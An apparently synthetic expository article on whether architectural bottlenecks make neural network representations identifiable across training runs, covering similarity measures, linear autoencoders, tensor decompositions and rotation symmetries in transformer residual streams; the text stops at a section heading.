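# Whether architectural bottlenecks make learned neural representations identifiable across models

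## What identifiability means and how two networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new vector to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each coordinate of that vector is a unit, or neuron. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures the error on the training data. Training the same architecture twice, from two random starts and usually with the data in a different order, produces two different sets of weights. Researchers call each training a run, or a seed, after the number that sets the random generator.

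Two runs often reach the same accuracy and give mostly the same answers, but they may do so by different internal means. A representation is the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for each input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that if the outputs of two models differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But two models with the same outputs may still have quite different representations. A feature is a direction or coordinate in the space of activations that somebody proposes as a meaningful part, such as a unit that responds to curved edges. If runs do not share features, a researcher who analyses one network learns about one set of weights, and perhaps not much about the architecture or the task.

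Many architectures contain a bottleneck, a place where the activations must satisfy some constraint. Sometimes the constraint leaves a network so few ways to arrange its features that separate training runs have to agree. Whether this happens depends on the constraint, and even more on how agreement is defined.

### Identifiability up to a group

Requiring identical activations is too strict a test of whether two networks have the same representation. Swapping units 3 and 7 in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function exactly the same, and nothing in training favours one numbering over the other. Any useful definition of "the same representation" must therefore ignore how units are numbered. Researchers disagree about how many other differences it should ignore.

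When runs A and B receive the same inputs, A's activations form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and B's form a matrix Y. Klabunde and colleagues call X and Y equivalent, with respect to a set of transformations, if a member of the set turns one into the other. The set should be a mathematical group, meaning that it includes the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The practical reason, given in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), is that the comparison then gives the same result whether one aligns A to B or B to A. A representation is identifiable up to a group if any two optimal solutions of the training problem are equivalent in this sense, which is a stronger claim when the group is smaller.

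From loose to strict, the groups that matter are these:

- **Any invertible map.** X and Y are equivalent as long as they tell the same inputs apart, however much one bends the other. This is close to no claim at all. Mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, stays constant under every such map, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reject it for that reason: in a fully invertible network it gives every pair of layers the same value.
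- **Invertible linear maps,** Y = XA. Whatever a linear readout can extract from X, another linear readout can extract from Y. Distances and angles between inputs may change.
- **Rotations,** Y = XQ with QᵀQ = I, reflections included. All distances and angles between inputs survive, but a unit of A may correspond to a mixture of many units of B.
- **Permutations with rescaling.** Each unit of A is some unit of B on a different scale, possibly with its sign flipped. Only here does it make sense to speak of the same neuron in two networks.
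- **Exact equality.**

For a layer of 512 units, an invertible linear map has 262,144 free parameters, a rotation has 130,816, and a permutation with rescaling has 512, plus the choice of order. So a theorem that identifies a representation "up to rotation" leaves about half as many free parameters as one that identifies it up to an invertible linear map.

The classes of transformations in this list are not fully nested, because stretching one unit and not another is not a rotation. Permutations with rescaling are rotations only if every scaling factor is 1 or −1 (the signed permutations). As Kornblith and colleagues note, a measure that ignores both rotations and unequal stretching ignores every invertible linear map, because every invertible matrix can be written as a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

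Researchers disagree about which group of transformations a comparison should ignore. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues argued for all invertible linear maps, because the next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W, and replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W does not change the output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such maps do affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and separate runs develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), so the relative scale of directions carries information worth keeping. They therefore chose to ignore only rotations and a uniform change of scale. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) argues for ignoring even fewer transformations, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, acts along the axes, so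 the axes may not be arbitrary.

The later weights can absorb A⁻¹, but the earlier part of the network must also be able to produce XA. It can if the layer ends in a linear map. If the layer ends in a ReLU, its outputs are never negative, and most choices of A would require negative ones. The correct group therefore depends on the layer, which is why the kind of bottleneck matters.

### Agreement between runs, and agreement with the source of the data

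*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable" in this literature. Both of its definitions allow a tolerance ε, since exact agreement is unrealistic for trained networks.

Statistical identifiability compares runs only with each other. Let f and f′ be the representation functions of any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss. The model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a group H if, for every such pair, some h in H satisfies ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε. This means the two representations differ by at most ε after a single allowed transformation. Setting ε = 0 gives identifiability up to H as defined above.

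Structural identifiability relates a model's representation to the process that generated the data. Suppose hidden factors u, such as an object's position and size, produced each image. The model ε-nearly identifies u up to H if every minimiser f satisfies ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε for some h in H.

Structural identifiability is the stronger property. If two runs each come within ε of u after their own transformations, the transformed runs lie within 2ε of each other. Undoing one of the transformations then makes the runs themselves agree, up to a member of H. For rotations the gap remains 2ε, but for general linear maps this step could magnify it, so Nelson and colleagues require the group to be bounded in the near-identifiable case. The converse is false. In their example, everyone who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve gets the same slope under the usual conditions, but nobody recovers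 the curve. Networks could likewise agree perfectly on features that don't correspond to anything in particular.

Two details of these definitions complicate comparison with experiments. First, the definitions concern minimisers of the expected loss, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If two trained runs disagree, one or both may have stopped short of a minimum, so the disagreement does not refute an identifiability theorem. Agreement does not prove identifiability either, because training may favour one minimum among many. Second, the norm takes the worst case over inputs (ignoring a set of probability zero), whereas experiments nearly always report averages.

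### Four constraints under one name

Writers use the word "bottleneck" for at least four things:

- A linear low-rank bottleneck forces a linear map through fewer dimensions than its input and output have, with no nonlinearity in between.
- An elementwise nonlinearity applies a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, and need not reduce the number of dimensions at all.
- A sparse code lets only a few coordinates be active for any one input, though it may have far more coordinates than the data have dimensions.
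- A narrow nonlinear code is a low-dimensional layer with a nonlinear encoder before it and a nonlinear decoder after it.

There is no reason to expect these constraints to leave the same group behind.

### What each measure ignores

For every similarity measure, the transformations that do not change its score form a group. In the formulas below, the columns of X and Y have mean zero, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

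Linear regression predicts each unit of network A from all the units of network B and reports the share of variance explained, R² = 1 − min ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖², where X and Y are the activations of A and B and the minimum is over all matrices W. Any invertible linear map of Y leaves R² unchanged, because W can be adjusted to undo it, but only rotations and uniform scaling of X do, so the score is asymmetric. If B has n linearly independent units and there are n inputs, regression fits any target exactly, and R² is 1 whatever A has learned. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. This can happen in practice, because some layers of convolutional networks have more units than the training set has examples.

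*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts centred kernel alignment (CKA) among the most widely used measures. CKA compares inner products between inputs rather than individual units. Each network's representations give a square table of inner products, with one entry for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. For centred activation matrices X and Y, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). It is unaffected by rotation, which preserves inner products, and by uniform scaling, which the division cancels. CKA weights each direction by the variance along it, so a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that two training runs of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes shared a subspace of about 10 dimensions in the last pooling layer, which has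 64 units.

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y closest to X and measures the remaining distance, min ‖X − YQ‖. This distance depends on overall scale, so researchers commonly normalise both matrices first. A distance of zero then means that the two representations are identical up to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

One-to-one matching replaces the rotation with a permutation. It pairs each unit of A with one unit of B to maximize the average correlation. This is a standard assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time proportional to the cube of the number of units. The score stays the same if the units are reordered, or if any unit's activations are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant.

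A looser variant pairs each unit of A with its best match in B, even if that match is already paired with another unit, and this can give misleading scores. Khosla and Williams construct two networks of three units each, whose responses do not overlap, and a third network of six units that contains both sets. Under the looser rule, each small network scores a perfect 1 against the large one, while the small networks score 0 against each other. Khosla and Williams's own method, soft matching, spreads the pairing evenly over all the units and gives 0.5 for each comparison with the large network.

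The remaining two measures compare directions instead of activations. They are common in work on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a model's activations from a sparse code. Researchers treat the columns of an autoencoder's decoder, called its dictionary, as features. The first measure matches the columns of two dictionaries by cosine similarity and counts the share of pairs above a chosen threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) defines the second, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), as the mean absolute cosine similarity over the best one-to-one matching. PW-MCC ignores the order, length and sign of the columns. It uses only the decoder weights, so two features can match perfectly and still be active on different inputs.

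### One pair of networks, two verdicts

Let network A have two units, one for the brightness of an image and one for the size of the object in it. Over the dataset the two quantities are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Network B has the same two quantities rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

B's units also have variance 1 and no correlation with each other. But neither is a brightness unit or a size unit.

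Regression recovers x₁ as (y₁ − y₂)/√2 and x₂ as (y₁ + y₂)/√2 without error, so R² = 1. For CKA, with n inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal n times the identity matrix, and YᵀX is n times a rotation. The numerator is then 2n² and the denominator is (n√2)² = 2n², so CKA = 1. The Procrustes distance is 0. But the correlation between y₁ and x₁ is 1/√2, about 0.71, and no other pair has a higher correlation, so the best single unit in B explains half the variance of a unit in A.

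The gap widens with more units. A rotation can spread each of 64 independent features evenly over 64 units, so that every unit-to-unit correlation has size 1/√64 = 0.125, while R² and CKA remain at 1.

CKA can also be a stricter test than matching. In a second toy case, B keeps A's units unmixed but multiplies the first by 10. Matching by correlation now gives a perfect score, while CKA falls to 101/(√2 · √10001), which also happens to be about 0.71.

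| Measure | What leaves the score unchanged | Rotation by 45° | One unit scaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, R² | invertible linear maps of the predictor; rotation and uniform scaling of the target | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised (0 = identical) | rotation, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one correlation | order; offset and positive scale of each unit | 0.71 | 1 |
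| Share of directions with cosine above 0.70 | order, length | 100% | 100% |
| Share of directions with cosine above 0.75 | order, length | 0% | 100% |
| PW-MCC | order, length, sign | 0.71 | 1 |

The two threshold rows differ only in a cut-off that a researcher picks by hand, but that difference changes the result under rotation from complete agreement to none.

Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks and both be right. Something like this happened with the intermediate layers of independently trained networks, which earlier work had suggested had little similarity. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different starting weights and, for each layer of one, looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3 per cent of the time, and linear regression did so 45.4 per cent of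 the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps of either network's activations, picked it 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. On transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the measures did reasonably well. These results are good evidence that CKA can match layers, but not that individual units match, because CKA would have given the same scores if each network's activations had been randomly rotated.

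Khosla and Williams applied that rotation to the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The layer has 64 filters, many of which are recognisable edge detectors. After a random rotation of the 64-dimensional space, hardly a trace of the edge detectors remained, although the original and rotated filters count as the same representation under CKA and Procrustes distance. They also compared two runs of a deeper image network. As they gradually rotated one run away from its own axes, the matched correlation between the units of the two runs fell steadily.

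## What a linear low-rank bottleneck determines

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the architecture builds W as a product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The r numbers in Ax, called the code here, are all that the rest of the network can learn about x from this layer. (Inputs are column vectors in this section, so matrices act from the left.) Now take any invertible r × r matrix M, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The product does not change:

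(BM⁻¹)(MA) = B(M⁻¹M)A = BA.

The code has changed from Ax to MAx, but later layers receive only BAx, so nothing they compute is any different.

If W has rank exactly r, the only freedom in factoring it is an invertible linear map of the code. Suppose two runs learn the same W, one as BA and the other as B′A′. The rows of A and the rows of A′ both span the row space of W, so A′ = MA for some invertible M, and the second run's code is M times the first's. Then BA = B′MA, and because the rows of A are linearly independent, B = B′M.

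W fixes the subspace of input directions that the layer discards and the r-dimensional subspace of outputs that it can produce. It does not fix axes, lengths or angles inside the code. A single code unit means very little here, because a suitable invertible matrix M turns it into any nonzero combination of the units.

### Attention heads and low-rank adapters

An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, contains two products of this kind. The head multiplies the vector at position i by a matrix W_Q to get a query and the vector at position j by W_K to get a key. The inner product of the two is a score, x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j. Replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves every score unchanged. The head then multiplies each position's vector by a third matrix, W_V, averages the results with weights that depend on the scores, and multiplies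 the average by W_O. Averaging is linear, so W_V and W_O affect the output only through the product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ therefore leaves the output unchanged for any invertible N, which can be chosen independently of M.

In a model with vectors of 768 numbers and heads of 64 dimensions, W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 weights, but 4,096 of those degrees of freedom have no effect, because any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M applied to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. Two runs can therefore be compared by their products W_QᵀW_K, but not by individual query coordinates. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their position in the text. M must then commute with those rotations, which generally leaves one angle and one scale for each pair of coordinates. The rotations do not restrict the corresponding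 freedom in W_O and W_V.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a low-rank correction BA, so that the layer computes W₀ + BA. *Exact Learning Dynamics of Bottlenecked and Wide Deep Linear Networks*, a study of how narrow and wide two-layer linear networks learn, gives LoRA modules as a practical example of a low-dimensional bottleneck. The ambiguity in the factors can cause mistakes when adapters are compared or merged. For example, (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same correction (the case M = −I), but averaging their factors gives zero. Working with the products BA avoids this problem.

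### What a linear autoencoder learns

So far we have taken W as given. Whether training determines W is a separate question, and linear autoencoders are simple enough that we can answer it completely for them. A linear autoencoder encodes an input x as k numbers, Ax, and decodes them as BAx. Training minimises the mean squared distance between x and BAx. We assume the data have mean zero.

Every reconstruction lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of B. The best reconstruction of x is the nearest point in that subspace, so the error is the variance of the data outside it. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal directions of the data (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), with variances σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … (its eigenvalues). A k-dimensional subspace captures variance Σ wᵢσᵢ², where wᵢ is the squared length of uᵢ's projection onto the subspace. Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to k.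 The captured variance is greatest when the k largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the best BA projects the data onto the span of the first k principal directions.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) credits Bourlard and Kamp (1988) with describing these minima, and Baldi and Hornik (1989) with extending the analysis to all points where the gradient is zero. All such points other than the minima are saddle points. Those that use all k dimensions keep a wrong set of principal directions, and rotating one of these towards an omitted direction with larger variance lowers the error. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, because there are none.

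Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates z₁, z₂ and z₃, with variances 4, 2 and 1, and the code has width 2. Dropping z₃ gives an error of 1, compared with 2 for z₂ and 4 for z₁. Every run that converges therefore keeps the plane of z₁ and z₂, so the subspace and BA are unique. The axes within that plane can differ between runs. One run may have the code (z₁, z₂) and another the code (z₁ + z₂, z₂), with a decoder that subtracts the extra z₂. Regression recovers either code from the other with R² = 1, but their linear CKA is only 0.77. The units are uncorrelated in the first run and have a correlation of 0.58 in the second.

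If the variances are instead 4, 1 and 1, every plane that contains the z₁ direction leaves an error of exactly 1, so one run may keep z₁ and z₂ while another keeps z₁ and z₃. No invertible linear map relates the two codes, because z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated. Predicting the code (z₁, z₂) from the code (z₁, z₃) gives R² = 0.8, all of it from z₁. The product BA also differs between the runs, so they compute different functions, and no rule for choosing between factorisations of a given product can remove this ambiguity.

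### Equal weight decay leaves a rotation

Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, here by adding λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss. The simplest case has one input dimension and one code unit, with weights a and b and data of variance 4. Without the penalty, every pair with ba = 1 is a minimum, but with λ = 1 the only minima are a = b = √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.87 and a = b ≈ −0.87.

With more units, Kunin and colleagues use the fact that, for an invertible matrix M, ‖M‖² + ‖M⁻¹‖² is smallest when M is a rotation or reflection. Each singular value s of M, a factor by which M stretches some direction, contributes s² + 1/s² to the sum. This contribution is at least 2, with equality only when s = 1. If every singular value is 1, M preserves all lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection.

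For the autoencoder they prove that the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other, A = Bᵀ, wherever the gradient vanishes. If the top k variances all exceed λ, the minima are

B = U D Oᵀ.

Here the columns of U are the first k principal directions, D is diagonal with entries √(1 − λ/σᵢ²), and O is any rotation or reflection. (This uses the mean squared error; for a summed error, λ must grow with the number of inputs.) The code drops any direction with variance below λ. In the 4, 2, 1 example with λ = 0.5, the code of every run is (0.94z₁, 0.87z₂) after some rotation or reflection. Linear CKA between runs is therefore 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, but the individual units are still arbitrary mixtures of z₁ and z₂.

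An analyst can undo the mixing after training by computing the decoder's singular value decomposition. The formula for B has the rotation-stretch-rotation form of that decomposition, so the computation returns the principal directions up to sign, provided the entries of D differ. They do if the variances differ.

Kunin and colleagues came to this result while trying to explain why Plaut (2018) had been able to recover the principal directions from a trained decoder in this way, when the freedom of M seemed to rule that out. They read the code and found that the training used ordinary weight decay. The penalty has to apply to A and B separately, because a penalty on their product, λ‖BA‖², leaves M completely free. When they trained autoencoders of width 9 on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions only with the separate penalties.

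### Ordering the axes

Training has to treat the code units differently to align each one with a principal direction. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives each unit its own penalty, λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λ_k, on its incoming and outgoing weights. A unit with penalty λ that encodes a direction of variance σ² with optimal weights contributes 2λ − λ²/σ² to the loss. The total is therefore smallest when the units with the largest penalties encode the directions with the smallest variances.

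For the 4, 2, 1 example, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, the correct order costs

2(0.1 + 0.5) − (0.01/4 + 0.25/2) = 1.0725,

and the swapped order costs 1.1325. Bao and colleagues prove that mixtures of principal directions are not even stationary points, and that the correct order is the only minimum. The only freedom left is the sign of each unit. The theorem requires distinct variances, and the largest penalty must be smaller than the smallest variance in the code.

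Nested dropout orders the units without a penalty. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014), each training step draws a random number b and deletes every code unit after the b-th. The loss is therefore an average over autoencoders of every width, which all share the same weights. When b = 1, only the first unit remains, and the loss is lowest when it projects the data onto u₁. When b = 2, the first two units together must project onto u₁ and u₂. The second unit's contribution is the difference between these two projections, which is the projection onto u₂ alone. The same argument applies to each later unit. Every value of b must have positive probability. If b is never 2, units 2 and 3 are always kept or deleted together, and they can mix. Rippel and colleagues prove that the solution exactly matches principal component analysis (PCA), the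 standard method for finding principal directions, under the added constraint that the decoder's columns are orthonormal. This constraint also fixes the scale of each unit, which the subtraction does not determine.

Both methods work in theory but are slow in practice. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but converges slowly to the right rotation, because the loss is nearly flat in that direction. The number of steps it needs grows with the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature at the minimum. For a version of nested dropout that uses the average loss instead of random cuts, Bao and colleagues show that this ratio is at least 8σ₁²(k − 1)²/(σ₁² − σ_k²). At width k = 20, the ratio is more than 2,888 even with the best possible choice of probabilities for b. Their bound for unequal penalties also gets worse as the code widens.

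Their experiments were consistent with this. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, neither method got reasonably close to the principal directions within 50,000 passes through the data once the code was wide enough. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, sped up both methods but did not solve the problem. A modified update rule, which also applies a small rotation to the code and the opposite rotation to the decoder at each step, did much better, so the problem is not inherent to iterative training.

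The slow stage barely changes the training or validation loss, so two runs of a model with a proven unique solution can appear to have converged while their codes are still rotated differently.

### When variances tie

All of these methods distinguish directions by their variance, so they fail when variances are equal. If σ₁² = σ₂², the loss 2λ − λ²/σ² is the same whichever direction each unit carries, and nested dropout does not favor either order. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, describe what PCA can recover when independent sources have passed through a map that preserves lengths and angles. If all the variances are distinct, it recovers each source up to sign. If some are equal, the sources within each tied group remain mixed by an unknown rotation, and if all are equal, the whole code does. They add that measured variances are never exactly equal, so software may return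 the same arbitrary axes every time it processes the same data. The axes then agree across runs only because of chance variation in that sample.

σ-PCA uses the shape of the distribution to separate tied directions. Take two independent variables that are uniform on an interval, each with variance 1. Every direction in their plane has variance 1, so PCA has nothing to go on. But the average fourth power is 1.8 along either axis and 2.4 along the diagonal, because a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian. For two Gaussian variables it is 3 in every direction, and nothing can pick out the axes.

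Older methods already exploited this with a nonlinear function such as tanh, but they first had to rescale the data so that every direction had variance 1, and they lost the ordering by variance in the process. Kanavati and colleagues put the rescaling inside the model. Their loss is the mean squared distance between x and

W Σ h(Σ⁻¹Wᵀx),

where W has orthonormal columns, Σ holds the standard deviations of the code units, and h is the nonlinear function. Dividing by Σ puts every unit on the same scale before h acts, and multiplying by Σ afterwards restores the variances. They also drop the decoder's contribution to the gradient, which would otherwise swamp the encoder's when the code is narrower than the data. The map from x to the code, Wᵀx, is still linear.

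σ-PCA leaves only the sign of each unit and the order of units with equal variance undetermined. It assumes that the components are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. Its convergence guarantee is only local, and the case for global convergence rests on simulations of related methods. σ-PCA also can't fully resolve the ambiguity in the 4, 1, 1 example at width 2. It can stop the second unit from mixing z₂ and z₃, but if the two have the same distribution, a run may still keep either one.

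### The same function with a different hidden geometry

Removing the bottleneck is one way to see how much it contributes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses linear networks without a bottleneck, in which the single hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. Each network learns to map inputs X to given targets, using weights W₁ in the first layer and W₂ in the second. The paper describes every pair of weights that achieves the lowest possible error, regardless of how training reached it.

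In a wide hidden layer, representations that solve the same task can differ by much more than an invertible matrix M. Some input directions vary across the data but are irrelevant to the targets. The first layer can copy them into spare hidden dimensions, and the second layer can give them zero weight or cancel them out. Braun and colleagues show this with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They choose weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

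Suppose instead that the hidden layer has r units, the network has r outputs, and the targets need all r of them. W₂ is then square and invertible, so the hidden vector is W₂⁻¹ times the output. The hidden layer therefore can't encode inputs that don't affect the output. The bottleneck makes runs that reach the minimum agree up to an invertible linear map, which is as much agreement as the factorisation argument allows.

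Braun and colleagues then ask which further requirements fix the hidden geometry, meaning the kind of inner-product table that CKA compares. They distinguish four classes of solutions:

| Class of solution | Minimised in addition to the error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |
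| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |

In both unique cases, the hidden vectors are fixed up to a rotation or reflection. Equal weight decay again leads to the minimum-weight-norm solutions, which have the form W₂ = U√S Rᵀ and W₁ = R√S Vᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map and R is any matrix with orthonormal columns. The two geometries generally differ, but they coincide when the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different geometries, each fully determined, because their training penalised different quantities.

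Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights selects a particular representational geometry, while low error on new data and robustness to input noise do not. Weight noise raises the expected loss by an amount that depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and the minimum-representation-norm solutions are exactly those for which the loss rises least. They suggest this may explain why separately trained systems often resemble each other, but they call it an inductive bias, not a general law.

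Their simulations also give a reason to be careful with regression scores. The simulations changed the weights at random while keeping the solutions perfect, then compared the hidden layers. R² depended mostly on which class the solutions came from, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions carry extra, irrelevant input directions that minimum-norm solutions lack, so they predict minimum-norm solutions well but are poorly predicted by them.

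The complete description applies only to linear networks. In a network with 1,024 ReLU units that classifies handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues could still reshape the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Keeping the predicted classes the same is a weaker condition than preserving the function, because the network's confidence in each class could change. Other changes altered the geometry while preserving the function exactly.

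### Why three-way arrays are different

Low rank can determine individual factors when the data form a three-way array instead of a matrix. Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann (2017), in *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning*, explain the contrast with a problem from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman tested a group of students and tried to explain their scores by how much of two hidden abilities each student had and each test required. But a table of scores is a matrix, so an invertible 2 × 2 matrix M can mix the two abilities without changing any predicted score.

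Suppose the students take the same tests under several conditions, and each condition changes how much each ability counts. The scores now form a three-way array, or tensor, with entries

T_ijk = Σ_s a_is b_js c_ks,

where s runs over r hidden factors. The scores under condition k form a matrix T_k = A C_k Bᵀ, where A holds the students' abilities, B holds the tests' demands, and C_k is diagonal and holds the weights of the factors under that condition. Every condition shares the same A and B.

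If A and B are square and invertible and no weight is zero, two conditions are enough to find the factors:

T₁T₂⁻¹ = A C₁Bᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹C₂⁻¹A⁻¹ = A(C₁C₂⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of a matrix that one can compute from the scores. These eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale if the ratios on the diagonal of C₁C₂⁻¹ all differ. Jennrich's algorithm, which Rabanser and colleagues describe, uses this idea with random combinations of slices. It becomes numerically unstable when two ratios are close, and recovering A from the scores has the same problem.

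Kruskal's condition covers more general cases. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k of its columns is linearly independent. If A, B and the matrix C of weights (one row per condition, one column per factor) have k-ranks k_A, k_B and k_C, then the factors are unique up to order and scale whenever

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2.

With two abilities and k-ranks of 2, the sum is 6, the minimum the condition requires. If the columns of C are proportional, so that every condition weights the abilities in the same ratio, k_C drops to 1 and the condition fails. All the slices are then multiples of a single matrix, so Spearman's problem returns. The number of factors can exceed the dimension of the students' or the tests' vectors. For example, k-ranks of 3, 3 and 4 satisfy the condition for four factors.

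For an array with N directions, the right-hand side becomes 2r + N − 1. For a matrix, this equals 2r + 1, which two matrices with r columns each can never reach. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the factors are ambiguous, but the matrix M shows that they are ambiguous when there are two or more.

Whether the factors are unique also depends on the kind of low rank. The Tucker decomposition, another common way to compress a tensor, lets every factor along one direction interact with every factor along the others through a small core array. The core can absorb an invertible matrix just as B absorbs M⁻¹, so the factors are generally not unique. Uniqueness in the three-way case comes from reusing the same factors in different proportions across slices. A linear layer applies the same matrix BA to every input, which amounts to a single slice, so it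 lacks this variation.

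## The residual stream and the output layer of language models

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector of d numbers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, and the running sum is the residual stream. An unembedding matrix turns each final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities.

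The stream is narrower than the layers on either side of it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained transformers whose stream has 768 dimensions, while each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that works on every position separately) has 3,072 nonlinear hidden units. The hidden units of one block can influence those of the next only through the stream, a 768-dimensional sum on which no elementwise nonlinearity acts. The stream is therefore a linear low-rank bottleneck, with the usual factorisation ambiguity, but all the layers share it and so must also share any ambiguity it leaves.

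### One rotation, absorbed everywhere

Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, a feed-forward block computes

x_next = x + W_out φ(W_in x),

where φ is the nonlinearity. Take any rotation Q, replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out, and suppose that the incoming vector is Qx instead of x. The block now computes

Qx + Q W_out φ(W_in QᵀQx) = Q(x + W_out φ(W_in x)).

The hidden units receive the same inputs as before, and the new output is the old output rotated by Q. Multiplying W_Q, W_K and W_V on the right by Qᵀ, and W_O on the left by Q, does the same for attention. Rotating every token's embedding by Q introduces the rotation, and replacing the unembedding U with UQᵀ undoes it, so every logit stays the same.

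Q has to be the same matrix in every layer, because each layer adds its update to the vector that earlier layers produced, and the update and the vector must use the same coordinates. A twelve-layer model therefore has only one free rotation of its stream. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) count this rotation among the symmetries that a language model's architecture creates, and use it to motivate a new optimiser.

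Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could take the place of Q. But transformers normalise the stream before each block uses it, many of them with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so rotating and normalising give the same result in either order. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths of different inputs by different factors, and the later weights can't compensate because they are the same for every input. The only transformations RMSNorm allows are therefore rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

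Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Han (2026) points out in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* that this gain commutes with only some rotations. But the next operation is a matrix multiplication, so one can fold the gains into that matrix. The resulting network has no gains but computes the same function, and its residual stream can be rotated freely.

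The gains do restrict the rotation in models that use one matrix E for both embedding and unembedding, as Oskin's do. In these models, the final gains, written as a diagonal matrix Γ, can't be folded into a separate unembedding matrix. A rotation Q would therefore change the gains to QΓQᵀ, which must also be diagonal. If all the gains differ, this holds only when Q is a signed permutation.

LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. The rotation must then keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, up to sign. For a stream of 512 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters only from 130,816 to 130,305.

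Sharing an unembedding is a far stronger constraint. If two runs use the same frozen unembedding U, the rotation Q must satisfy UQᵀ = U. The token vectors of a large vocabulary normally span the whole stream, in which case Q must be the identity. If they span only k dimensions, Q can still rotate the other d − k.

### The axes that Adam prefers

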